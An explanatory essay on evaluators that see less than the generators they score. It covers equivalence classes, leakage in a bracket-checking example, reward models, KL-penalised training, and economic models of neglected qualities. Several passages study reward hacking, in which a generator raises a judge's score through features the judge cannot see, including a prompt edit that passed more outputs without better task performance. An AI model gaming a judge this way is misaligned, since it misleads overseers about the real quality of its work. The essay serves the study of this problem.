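# When a judge is less expressive than the generator it evaluates

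## Judges, generators and what a judge cannot see

Developers of systems that generate text, programs, proofs or images can rarely check every output by hand. Instead, a second system or a person in a hurry gives each output a score or a yes or no. The score often depends on only part of the output, such as which words occur in it, how long it is, or whether its last line matches a stored answer. People who work on translation, spam filtering, image generation and language models have all seen faulty output pass, and have seen systems tuned for a high score do the intended task less faithfully.

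A small example comes from *SATQuest* (2025), which trains language models on logic puzzles. Each response must have a pair of tags around the reasoning, followed by a pair around the answer. One of the functions that score this layout is a keyword detector, which gives 0.25 points for each of the four tags that occurs exactly once. The tags can appear in 24 orders, and all of them earn the full 1.0, although only one is correct. A response with all four tags bunched together at the end also earns 1.0. The detector therefore can't test whether a text is valid and well nested (every part that opens inside another also closes inside it). It could do little damage in *SATQuest*, which adapted it from an open-source library, because it had a weight of only 0.05, against 1.0 for a correct answer, and a second function checked the order of the tags.

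A *judge* is anything that scores or filters outputs, such as a metric, a classifier, a language model or a person. In this example, the judge is the detector, and the *generator*, which produces the outputs, is the language model in training. The *target* is the property an output is meant to have, in this case the correct layout. The *feature map* φ turns an output into the description on which its score depends. For the tag detector, φ(x) lists how many times each of the four tags appears in the text x. All outputs with the same description form an *equivalence class*.

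The score then has the form s(x) = h(φ(x)), where h is the scoring rule. If two texts x and y have φ(x) = φ(y), then h(φ(x)) = h(φ(y)), whatever h is. Suppose a developer replaces the fixed quarter-points with a rule learned from a million labelled responses. Learning changes h, but h still receives the same four numbers for x and y. If 70% of the responses in a class have the right layout, the best any rule can do is accept the whole class and be wrong about 30% of it, or give every response in it a score of 0.7. More data only makes the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

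Exact ties are rarer when the description consists of continuous numbers, as it does for images, but a local version of the argument still holds. *ReDiF* (2025), a method for training fast image generators, uses a reward that depends on an encoder, a network that compresses an image of D numbers into a shorter list of d. The paper shows that there are at least D − d independent directions in which a small change to the image leaves the reward the same to first order. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, which is 786,432 numbers, and an encoder with 768 outputs, that is at least 785,664 directions. Many of them are probably faint pixel noise that nobody minds, and an equivalence class does harm only where its members differ on the target.

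The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the judges that train language models, and points out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument might receive the same score. It attributes this to limited model capacity, pass-or-fail checking and short context windows, which it combines into a single "compression operator". That is convenient for theory but less helpful to someone repairing a faulty judge, because the same wrong score can have causes that need quite different repairs.

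### Representation gap, learned bias, readout gap

A *representation gap* is a difference that matters to the target but that the judge cannot detect under any setting of its parameters. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested four models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor was paid by the doctor" implies that the doctor paid the actor, but "The doctor was paid by the actor", which contains the same words, does not. One of the models, Decomposable Attention, uses no information about word order, so both cases fall into one equivalence class and it must give them the same answer. Its accuracy was near zero on the cases where shared words suggest the wrong answer.

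A judge can also be limited by what it is shown. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, one of which gave a price per square foot, and then answered that the passages did not settle the cost. A language model that judged the answer alone found nothing wrong with it in three runs, but flagged the error when it was also given the passages. The paper explains this with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no processing of a description can recover information the description has lost. Using a more capable judge did not make up for the missing source. The most capable judge without the source reached an F1 score (a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided, with 1 as perfect) of 0.217, against 0.336 for a mid-tier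 judge with it. On another benchmark, judges without the source scored 0.565 to 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, presumably because a language model has some general knowledge it can use. With the source they scored 0.775 to 0.795. Most of the numerical predictions the paper drew from its theory failed, so its measurements are more trustworthy than the theory.

A representation gap calls for a new description, through either another architecture or more input. The tag detector is easy to repair. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) keeps a score for tag counts and adds a full point when the parts come in the right order, and the answer checker in *Structure Over Scale* (2026) tracks how deeply braces nest. Every richer description still has its own equivalence classes. The order-checking function in *SATQuest* gives full marks to four tags in the right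 order with nothing between them. *Structure Over Scale* deducts 0.6 points for empty reasoning, but a page of nonsense would escape the deduction.

Some differences between generators appear only when several outputs from each are compared. A generator that kept producing one flawless poem would earn the same average score as one that produced a thousand different flawless poems. As Livni and Mansour (2019) explain in *Graph-based Discriminators*, a test for repeats measures a relation between two outputs, so a judge that scores outputs one at a time cannot perform it.

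*Learned bias* is a preference for a surface feature in a judge that could have represented the target better. McCoy and colleagues found this in their experiment too. Their ESIM model, which has access to word order because it reads sentences in sequence, failed just as badly. BERT, then among the best language models, scored 0% on sentences with subject and object swapped, although earlier tests had shown that it could handle grammar that requires telling the two apart. The training data may explain these failures, since the rule "all the words match, so it follows" gives the right answer in 2,158 examples and the wrong one in only 261. When the researchers added more examples where the rule fails, the failures became less severe. Adding such examples could not help a model that discards word order. However, a model that works from grammatical trees did better on some of the cases after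 training on the same data, so a judge's design also affects how much it learns from scarce examples.

Models meant to score responses as people would can learn biases, the best known being a preference for longer responses. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied jargon in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. In training pairs where only one response contained jargon, people had picked that response just 54.4% of the time. Yet the trained models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs that differed mainly in jargon. Further training on pairs in which the worse response had extra jargon cut that disagreement by 17.1 percentage points.

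In a *readout gap*, the information is present inside the judge, but the final scoring step does not use it. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran 50 language-model judges on a benchmark where the answer that looks better is the worse one. The verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, reached 84.6% when trained on the same unchanged judges. That figure overstates what the judges encode, because always preferring the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. A better measure is the probe's accuracy with length and eight other surface features removed, which was 68.6%, against 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels. The remedy is a new scoring step that reads the judge's activations, which requires some human labels but no change to the judge.

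A probe does not always help. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage in using one on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a list of criteria. They also warn that what a probe can decode from a network may not be what the network used to reach its verdict. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) makes the same distinction for question-answering models, which can score a wrong candidate answer highest even when a probe on the hidden state finds the right one.

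### Measuring, selecting and training

How much a judge's blind spot matters depends on how people use the score. It matters least when they only measure a generator that stays fixed, as when a company compares two translation systems, because a wrong score doesn't change the outputs.

The second use is selection. In best-of-n sampling, a generator produces n candidates and the system returns the one the judge scores highest. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that any judge yields a generator if you propose candidates and test each one, and that selection with an approximate judge raises expected quality without guaranteeing a correct output. This improvement depends on higher scores going with higher quality among the sampled candidates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a larger pool also turns up rarer errors by the judge.

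The third use is to change the generator until it scores better. This usually means adjusting the network's weights, but rewriting its standing instructions can have a similar effect. Wahi reports that in one production system, a prompt edit that introduced the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

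### Reward models and KL divergence

Nobody can write down a scoring formula for qualities such as helpfulness, and people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers the second answer. Developers use many such pairs to train a *reward model*, a judge that gives any response a single number.

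Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that computes a weighted sum, r = η·φ, where φ is the network's internal summary of prompt and response (4,096 numbers in one common model) and η holds the weights. Training fits the scores to the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Only the difference in scores matters, so equal scores give a probability of 50% and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts φ as well as η, so a reward model's feature map is not fixed like a tag counter's. New data may therefore separate outputs that the old φ had merged, but training cannot change the input that reaches the network.

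Then, in reinforcement learning, the generator writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the generator more likely to produce the ones that scored well. Nobody shows the generator a correct response. If a program can check the answers, as with logic puzzles, it can replace the reward model.

Because the reward model is imperfect, developers usually keep the generator from wandering too far. They hold on to a copy from before this training, the *reference model*, and subtract a penalty for distance from it:

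maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the generator in training, π_ref is the reference model, E[r] is the average score of π's responses, and β sets how heavily distance counts. KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It measures how much more probable π makes its own responses than π_ref does, and it is zero when the two agree. If π_ref produces some type of response one time in a thousand, and π always produces it, with the same variety within that type, the divergence is log 1,000, about 10 bits or 6.9 nats (bits use base-2 logarithms, nats natural ones). Best-of-n sampling moves the output distribution only a little by this measure, at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 1.8 for sixteen candidates.

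A generator can stay close to the reference model and still exploit the judge. If one in ten of the reference model's responses already exploits a flaw in the judge, making every response do so moves the generator only 2.3 nats away. Wahi makes the general point that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit near the starting point, while a large one may lead to responses the judge scores accurately. *Reward hacking* means a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in the target, or at the target's expense. Wang and colleagues use the term only when the target gets worse; the wider sense also covers the prompt edit above, which left performance on the real job unchanged.

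### How much passes, and what appears unrewarded

*Leakage* measures how much bad output a judge with a blind spot lets through. It is the share of accepted outputs that fail the target, so it is defined only for a specific generator. If a generator writes each of the four tags once in random order, 23 out of 24 responses that the tag detector accepts are wrong, but almost none are wrong if the generator nearly always gets the order right.

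The other question is how much desirable structure a generator produces when the judge never rewards it. *SATQuest* rewarded models for correct final answers and for layout, but did not score their reasoning. Responses still grew longer early in training, as the models learned to write longer chains of reasoning. One model's accuracy on puzzles in mathematical notation rose from 12.9% to 70.8%, so at least some of the unscored text probably helped. But the same model's accuracy fell from 4.4% to 0.6% when the same kind of puzzle was told as a story. A smaller model, given puzzles in a machine-readable format, tended to produce long, incorrect reasoning.

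## How much passes: a worked example with brackets

Strings of brackets are simple enough that we can count exactly how many a judge lets through. In this example, each string has 10 opening and 10 closing round brackets. The target is a balanced string, in which every closing bracket pairs with an earlier opening one, as in `(()())` but not `())(()`. The judge counts the brackets of each kind and accepts a string if the totals match. Its feature map sends every string in the example to (10, 10), so they all fall into one equivalence class.

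There are 184,756 ways to arrange the 20 brackets, and all of them pass. Only 16,796 are balanced, or 1 in 11. With n pairs of brackets the share is 1 in n + 1, so the problem gets worse as strings get longer. At 50 pairs, only 1 passing string in 51 is balanced.

### Where the one in eleven comes from

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) draws a string as a path, with a step up for each opening bracket and a step down for each closing one. The height at any point is the number of brackets still open. Every string that passes ends at height zero, and a balanced string also never dips below zero.

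To count the unbalanced strings, we can find the first bracket in each that takes the path to −1, then change every later opening bracket to a closing one and vice versa. The result always has 9 opening and 11 closing brackets. The swap is reversible, because any string with 9 opening and 11 closing brackets must reach −1 somewhere, and swapping every bracket after the first such point restores the original. There are therefore as many unbalanced strings as arrangements of 9 opening and 11 closing brackets, which is 167,960. Subtracting that from 184,756 leaves 16,796 balanced strings. Many writers credit this trick to the mathematician Désiré André, wrongly according to *Four Proofs of the Ballot Theorem*.

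The Chung–Feller theorem, the subject of *Generalized Chung-Feller Theorems for Lattice Paths* (2009), explains the fraction more directly. If we sort the passing strings by how many of their 20 steps lie below zero, we get eleven groups (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20), and the theorem shows that all eleven are the same size. The balanced strings are the group with no steps below zero. Most passing strings are therefore not close to balanced, and the group with all 20 steps below zero is as large as the balanced group.

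### The same judge with different generators

The figure of 1 in 11 describes a generator that picks evenly among the passing strings. Its leakage is 10/11, or 90.9%.

Suppose that a generator writes balanced strings 95% of the time, and that its other strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Leakage falls to 5% with the same judge. If half of the faulty strings had unequal totals, the judge would catch those, and leakage would be 2.6%. A program that searches for the judge's mistakes can write ten closing brackets followed by ten opening ones every time, which raises leakage to 100%.

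A judge can reject most of a generator's strings and still pass mostly unbalanced ones. A generator that flips a coin for each bracket can write 1,048,576 different strings, and the judge rejects 82.4% of them. This raises the share of balanced strings from 1.6% to 9.1%, but leakage is still 90.9% because coin flips make all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets equally likely.

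### Distance in bits

KL divergence gives another way to describe what the judge misses. Let p be the target distribution, which gives each balanced string the same probability, and let q be the generator's distribution. Write c for the class a string belongs to. The probability of a string is the probability of its class times its probability within the class, so the logarithm of p(x)/q(x) splits into two parts. Averaging over strings from p gives the chain rule:

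KL(p ‖ q) = KL(p_φ ‖ q_φ) + average over c of KL(p(·|c) ‖ q(·|c))

Here p_φ and q_φ are the distributions of the descriptions that reach the judge, and the average weights each class by its probability under p. The total distance is the distance between p_φ and q_φ plus the average distance within the classes. The judge's score can reflect only the first of these.

For the generator that picks evenly among passing strings, that distance is 0, because every string from either source has the description (10, 10). Within the class, p gives each balanced string a probability of 1/16,796, which is 11 times the 1/184,756 that q gives it, so the distance within the class is log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. Each bit corresponds to halving a set of equally likely strings, so a better judge would have to halve the set about three and a half times. If q came first, as the generator does in the training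 penalty that keeps it near its reference model, the distance would be infinite, because q produces strings that p never produces.

Total variation distance is easier to read because it runs from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The string is balanced" has probability 1 under p and 1/11 under q, a difference of 10/11. Livni and Mansour's formula, half the sum of the absolute differences over all strings, gives the same answer, because the balanced and unbalanced strings each contribute 10/11 to the sum. No yes-or-no test of a single output can find a larger gap, and a test that uses only the totals finds none.

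| Generator | Accepted | Leakage | KL between feature distributions (bits) | KL within classes (bits) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip for each bracket | 17.6% | 90.9% | 2.50 | 3.46 | 0.984 |
| Even choice among passing strings | 100% | 90.9% | 0 | 3.46 | 0.909 |
| 95% balanced, evenly spread | 100% | 5% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| One balanced string, repeated | 100% | 0% | 0 | infinite | 0.9999 |
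| Only unbalanced strings | 100% | 100% | 0 | infinite | 1 |

Filtering the coin-flip generator with the judge removes 2.50 bits and leaves the other 3.46. The generator that repeats one balanced string shows that distance and leakage are different. It never fails the target, but it is almost as far from p as a generator that always fails, because it has none of p's variety.

### A checker with a limited memory

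The obvious improvement is to read the string from left to right and keep track of the height. The simplest device that can do this is a finite-state machine, which changes state with each symbol and accepts the string if it ends in an approved state. Moore (2019) explains in *Automata, languages, and grammars* that the machine has no memory beyond its current state, and that the number of states cannot depend on the length of the input.

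To track nesting up to depth d, the machine needs one state for each height from 0 to d, and one more for rejected strings. It rejects a string if a closing bracket appears at height 0. If the depth exceeds d, a strict checker also rejects the string. Everything it accepts is balanced, so its leakage is zero, but it rejects balanced strings nested deeper than d. A lenient checker instead stops tracking and lets the old judge decide by comparing the totals. It accepts every balanced string, but also any unbalanced string that has equal totals and exceeds depth d before a closing bracket appears at height 0.

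The strict checker's counts come from *A080935* (Bottomley, 2003), an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The lenient checker's counts follow from applying the swapping argument to both boundaries. The last column assumes that each string is chosen uniformly at random from those with equal totals.

| Depth limit d | Balanced strings the strict checker accepts | Unbalanced strings the lenient checker accepts | Leakage of the lenient checker |
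|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 (3.0%) | 23,426 | 58.2% |
| 4 | 9,842 (58.6%) | 3,705 | 18.1% |
| 6 | 16,016 (95.4%) | 170 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 16,778 (99.9%) | 1 | 0.006% |

The only unbalanced string left at d = 8 has nine opening brackets, then ten closing brackets, then one opening bracket. With 10 pairs, a limit of d = 10 removes every error and takes only 12 states. A finite-state machine can check any finite set of strings.

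A machine with a fixed number of states can't check brackets nested to unlimited depth. Strings of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 opening brackets give 101 different beginnings, so a machine with 100 states must reach the same state after at least two of them, say 40 brackets and 70 brackets. From then on, it processes any continuation of the two strings identically. If 40 closing brackets follow each, one string is balanced and the other still has 30 open brackets, but the machine must give both the same answer. A machine with a million states fails in the same way on longer strings.

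The argument also covers recurrent neural networks, which read a text symbol by symbol and carry a memory of fixed size. A network with u units, each storing a number of b bits, has at most 2^(ub) states, so no amount of training will enable it to handle every depth of nesting. This is a true representation gap, but it may never matter in practice. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves that 150 units are enough for one type of recurrent network to generate strings with 100,000 kinds of bracket nested three deep.

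### A counter, and a second kind of bracket

A counter removes the depth limit. The judge keeps one whole number, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. It rejects the string if the number ever falls below zero, and accepts it if the number ends at zero. These two conditions define a balanced string, so the judge makes no errors at any length, whatever the generator. The original judge does the same additions and subtractions but checks only the final total.

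The gap returns if we add curly brackets and require the two kinds to nest properly, so that `({})` is right and `({)}` is wrong. A judge with a separate counter for each kind accepts both strings. It accepts the set of strings that *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) calls Shuffle-Dyck, in which each kind of bracket is balanced but the two kinds can interleave freely.

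With five round pairs and five curly pairs, the two counters accept 325,909,584 strings. That is 42 balanced round strings, times 42 balanced curly ones, times 184,756 ways to interleave them. Only 4,232,592 of these, or 1 in 77, nest properly. If every accepted string is equally likely, leakage is 98.7%, higher than for the crude judge in the original problem.

Adding more counters would not help, and *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) explains why. A judge has to track which kinds of bracket are open and in what order, and with two kinds, m open brackets can form 2^m different sequences. The number of different values that a fixed set of counters can hold grows only as a power of the string's length, which is far slower. A stack is enough, because the judge can put each opening bracket on top and, when a closing bracket arrives, check that the top one matches and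 remove it.

A stack can't check everything that counters can. Merrill also considers strings made of some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. Two counters can check these, but one stack can't, because matching the a's against the b's uses up the stored a's before the c's arrive. Judges therefore can't all be ranked from weak to strong, and the right description of a judge depends on the target.

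### Judges that learn to count

Developers often train a judge from examples instead of writing its rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label bracket strings as correctly nested or not. They left out of the training data every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Counting the brackets therefore gave the same answer as checking their nesting on every training example. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

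The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 of the strings they had left out. Sixty-six networks accepted all of them, so they had learned only to count. Three rejected all of them. None of the 90 single-layer networks learned to check nesting, and 18 of them relied on whether the string began with an opening bracket. Among deeper networks, the same design could end up close to either counting or checking nesting, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so their failures are learned bias. The failure of every single-layer network may point to a representation gap, but training results alone can't prove one.

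Some networks also contained information about nesting in a form that did not help. Certain attention heads, the components that determine which earlier symbols a transformer draws on, picked out the places where the path was below zero. Of the deeper networks with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the misordered strings. But when the researchers evened out the attention in networks with one type of these heads, the networks rejected more of the misordered strings.

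Wang and Murfet showed how much the choice depends on the training data. They trained 100 networks on the original examples, and these rejected 31% of misordered strings on average. They trained another 100 with extra examples that were balanced except for two surplus closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject those examples, so the labels don't indicate which rule is right. Still, all 100 networks learned to count, and they rejected 0.4% of misordered strings. Adding strings with almost equal totals of opening and closing brackets instead raised the average to 49.7%.

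Wang and Murfet had predicted both shifts by measuring how tightly each solution constrains the network's weights, on the theory that training favours the looser of two solutions that fit equally well. The prediction for the surplus brackets worked as planned. They intended the almost equal strings to tighten the counting solution, but the strings loosened the nesting solution instead, which makes that result weaker evidence for the method.

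Even a good learned judge may have high leakage. Suppose a judge accepts every balanced string and rejects 90% of the misordered ones, a rejection rate that about a tenth of the 270 networks reached. If the generator picks evenly among strings with equal totals, it produces ten misordered strings for every balanced one. The judge accepts one of those ten on average, so half the strings it accepts are misordered, and leakage is 50%. With the generator that is already 95% right, leakage is about 0.5%.

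### Strings that nobody would write

The counts above weight every string equally, but real generators do not. Half of the 184,756 passing strings begin with a closing bracket, which hardly any programmer would type. Balanced strings chosen at random are also unusually deep. Their maximum depth grows roughly with the square root of their length, according to *Asymptotic behavior and moderate deviation principle for the maximum of a Dyck path* (2010), and only a quarter of those with 10 pairs stay within depth 3. In natural language, by contrast, Hewitt and colleagues note that clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go deeper than 3. A strict checker with a depth limit of 3 would reject three quarters of the balanced strings in the example but might reject almost nothing that people write.

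A crude judge may also be able to catch the errors that real generators make. *Guiding Large Language Models to Generate Computer-Parsable Content* (2024) gave language models a balanced string, with all the opening brackets first and then the closing ones, and measured how likely the next symbol was to be an error that no later symbols could correct. For the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019, the error rate passed 50% at an average length of 14 characters and 95% at 20. For Gemma, from 2024, the corresponding lengths were 194 and 282. The only bracket that can cause such an error is another closing one, which makes the totals unequal. The counting judge would therefore catch the mistake unless the model later added a surplus opening bracket that made the totals equal again.

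A generator's behavior can also change quickly. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, traced bracket errors in language models to unreliable components that outweighed reliable ones. Their correction raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100%. A leakage figure measured before such a change would be a poor guide to leakage after it.

The size of an equivalence class therefore shows how many different wrong outputs a judge could accept, but not how often a generator produces them. The same is true of the translation metric BLEU, which can give equal scores to an enormous number of word orders, most of them gibberish. Measuring a real generator's leakage requires checking a sample of its accepted outputs against the target by a more reliable method. If none of 300 independently drawn outputs fails, the leakage is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

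## What training does to qualities the judge ignores

Training against a judge changes how often a generator produces each kind of output. Qualities that don't affect the score can stay the same, get worse or improve. The usual training objective has an exact solution, which shows what stays the same.

### What the KL penalty keeps fixed

For the penalised objective introduced earlier, E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give the well-known solution:

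π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability of each response y is its old probability times a factor that depends only on its score. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that π* is optimal, we can solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every generator, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*.

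Two responses in the same equivalence class have the same score, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the reference model writes three correct answers for every wrong one within a class, the trained generator does too. Changing the relative probabilities within a class would add to the penalty, by the chain rule from the bracket example, without raising the score, so the optimum keeps them the same.

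Average quality can still fall, because training moves probability from one class to another. Suppose that a reference model writes short and long answers equally often, and that 80% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones are correct. The judge's score depends only on length, with 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the probability of each long answer by e², or about 7.4, before dividing by Z. Accuracy within each class stays the same, but the share of long answers rises from 50% to 88%, so overall accuracy falls from 70% to about 62%.

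Under the same rule, accuracy can't drop below 60%, the rate in the worse class, however small β becomes. If the long answers had been the more accurate ones, the same training would have raised accuracy to about 78%. In general, as developers weaken the penalty, the average of any quality changes in proportion to its covariance with the score. An ignored quality therefore falls if it is rarer among high-scoring outputs and rises if it is more common there. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats this kind of training as a tilt of the output distribution that helps when the learned reward matches true quality and can amplify errors when it doesn't.

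In best-of-n selection, too, the judge's scores determine which class the winner comes from, but within that class the winner is an ordinary draw from the reference model. In the example, the best of three answers is short only if all three are short, so 87.5% of the winners are long and 62.5% are correct, almost the same as after training. This assumes that the system breaks ties at random, since a rule such as "take the shortest" would act as a second judge.

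Training may depart from these ideal results in several ways. A real network may be unable to represent π*, and each update after one response also changes the probabilities of others, so proportions within a class can drift. Without a penalty, every mixture of top-scoring outputs satisfies the objective equally well, so the objective does not correct drift in the ignored qualities. Even small score differences can have large effects. With β = 0.02, a difference of 0.1 changes the relative odds of two responses by a factor of about 148.

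If the reward model is at fault, developers can try direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the generator to people's comparisons without first training a reward model. Shi and colleagues studied the case in which the reward model can't represent the true reward but the generator can represent the best behavior. This case is plausible, since one well-known system paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a generator of 175 billion. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, DPO finds the best generator, while training through the reward model may not. If the generator is the limited model instead, training through the reward model has the advantage. When data is limited and only a few features matter, a reward model can also learn from fewer comparisons than DPO. DPO doesn't correct for differences that the people making the comparisons failed to notice.

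### When qualities compete for effort

In the example, long answers happened to be less accurate from the start. Economists explain more generally that high scores often come with neglect elsewhere because effort is scarce. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents predicted that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. One teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1989.

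In their model, an employer can measure a worker's effort on task 1, with some noise, but not on task 2. The best rate of bonus pay for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring with effort on it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each task becomes with effort on the other. The denominator accounts for the worker's aversion to risk (ρ) and the noise in the measurement (σ²), and equals 1 if the measurement is exact.

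The outcome depends mostly on the sign of C₁₂. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and a bonus for task 1 draws effort away from task 2. Suppose that both tasks are worth 1 at the margin, that C₁₂ is half of C₂₂ and that measurement is exact. The best bonus is then 0.5 instead of 1, because every gain on task 1 brings a loss half as large on task 2. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, so effort on one makes the other easier. With C₁₂ the same size but negative, the best bonus rises to 1.5. Rewarding one quality can therefore improve another that the judge ignores, as may have happened with the unscored reasoning in *SATQuest*.

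Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. In another of their examples, a homeowner can check whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not how much attention the contractor pays to detail, without which the work is worthless. The contractor can move effort freely between the two and doesn't mind doing a moderate amount of work for a fixed wage. If offered any bonus for speed, the contractor would put all their effort into speed, so the fixed wage is best, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Similarly, a measurable quality can be left out of the reward in training, but this makes sense only if the generator already does acceptable work without being rewarded for that quality.

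Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them, with limited resources forcing trade-offs between attributes. They prove that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective and score higher, so the state would not be final.

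Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1.

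Whether that counts as a decline depends on the starting point. Suppose the system starts with 7 each for diversity and well-being and 1 each for revenue and engagement, a total of 16. If it shifts resources evenly, the total climbs to 20 and then falls to 14.1, so stopping early would have been much better than finishing. If it starts instead with 2 of each, a total of 8, even the final state is an improvement.

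Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimizing any incomplete objective can lead to arbitrarily large losses if two further conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is usually true when each attribute has diminishing returns. (Formally, the feasible states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set for every u.) Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, because a floor at zero, as above, limits the loss.

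The paper also examines remedies. If the machine holds the omitted attributes constant, every gain in its score can be a gain in value. A KL penalty has a similar effect within each equivalence class but not between classes, which is why accuracy could fall in the short/long example. The person can also keep revising the objective so that it contains the attributes that matter most at the time. Each revision guarantees an improvement over a short distance, but only if the machine never wastes resources. If it might greatly lower an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off immediately.

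### The finite-evaluation theorem

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the economic model to AI systems and conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation. Their four axioms are that output quality has N ≥ 2 dimensions, that the evaluation reduces these to K < N, that the system's behavior responds to the evaluation, and that the system's total effort is limited.

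The argument depends heavily on the further assumption that the system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, each of which increases with effort at a diminishing rate. If quality i has a true weight wᵢ and the evaluator gives it the weight rᵢ, its effective weight is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ when the evaluator scores it and (1 − λ)wᵢ when it does not. Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much behavior follows the evaluator rather than the true objective.

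At the optimum, one more unit of effort must bring the same weighted return on every quality, or moving some effort would improve the result. The ratio of effective to true weight is 1 − λ for every unscored quality and higher for every scored one, so effort moves from unscored to scored qualities. Since only one division of effort is best under the true weights, the new one must be worse. Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index, Dᵢ, and propose using it to predict which qualities a system will neglect.

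Suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the system has 100 units of effort to spend. An even split is best, with a total quality of 14.1. If the evaluator scores only the first quality, with the correct weight, and λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The system then spends 80 units on the first quality and 20 on the second, and the total falls to 13.4.

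The theorem compares this split with the best use of the same effort, not with the system's behavior before training, so a quality can be neglected in this sense and still improve. If training also made the system three times as productive, giving it 300 units of effort, 60 would go to the unscored quality. A perfectly motivated system with 100 units would give that quality 50.

A single score can combine any number of qualities, so a reward model that outputs one score doesn't necessarily leave most of the quality space uncontrolled. Wang and Huang claim that it does, because such a model has K = 1 however large the network that computes the score. But suppose the score equals the true objective, the weighted sum of all N qualities. Then rᵢ = wᵢ for every quality, every effective weight equals the true weight, every distortion index is 1, and the system divides its effort perfectly. Similarly,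 the counter that checked brackets made no errors, although it output only yes or no.

They argue that a single score lets a system improve in only one direction, that of the score's steepest increase. But the system needs only one direction if it is the right one. A single number doesn't show which quality was lacking, which matters to a developer who wants to repair the system, but this loss doesn't change where the maximum is. K should therefore count the qualities that affect the score, whatever the length of the evaluator's output. With K defined this way, the theorem depends on some qualities being omitted and effort being scarce. Giving a scored quality the wrong weight also causes distortion, and the theory is better supported in this case. For example, some reward models overvalue length, as a later section discusses.

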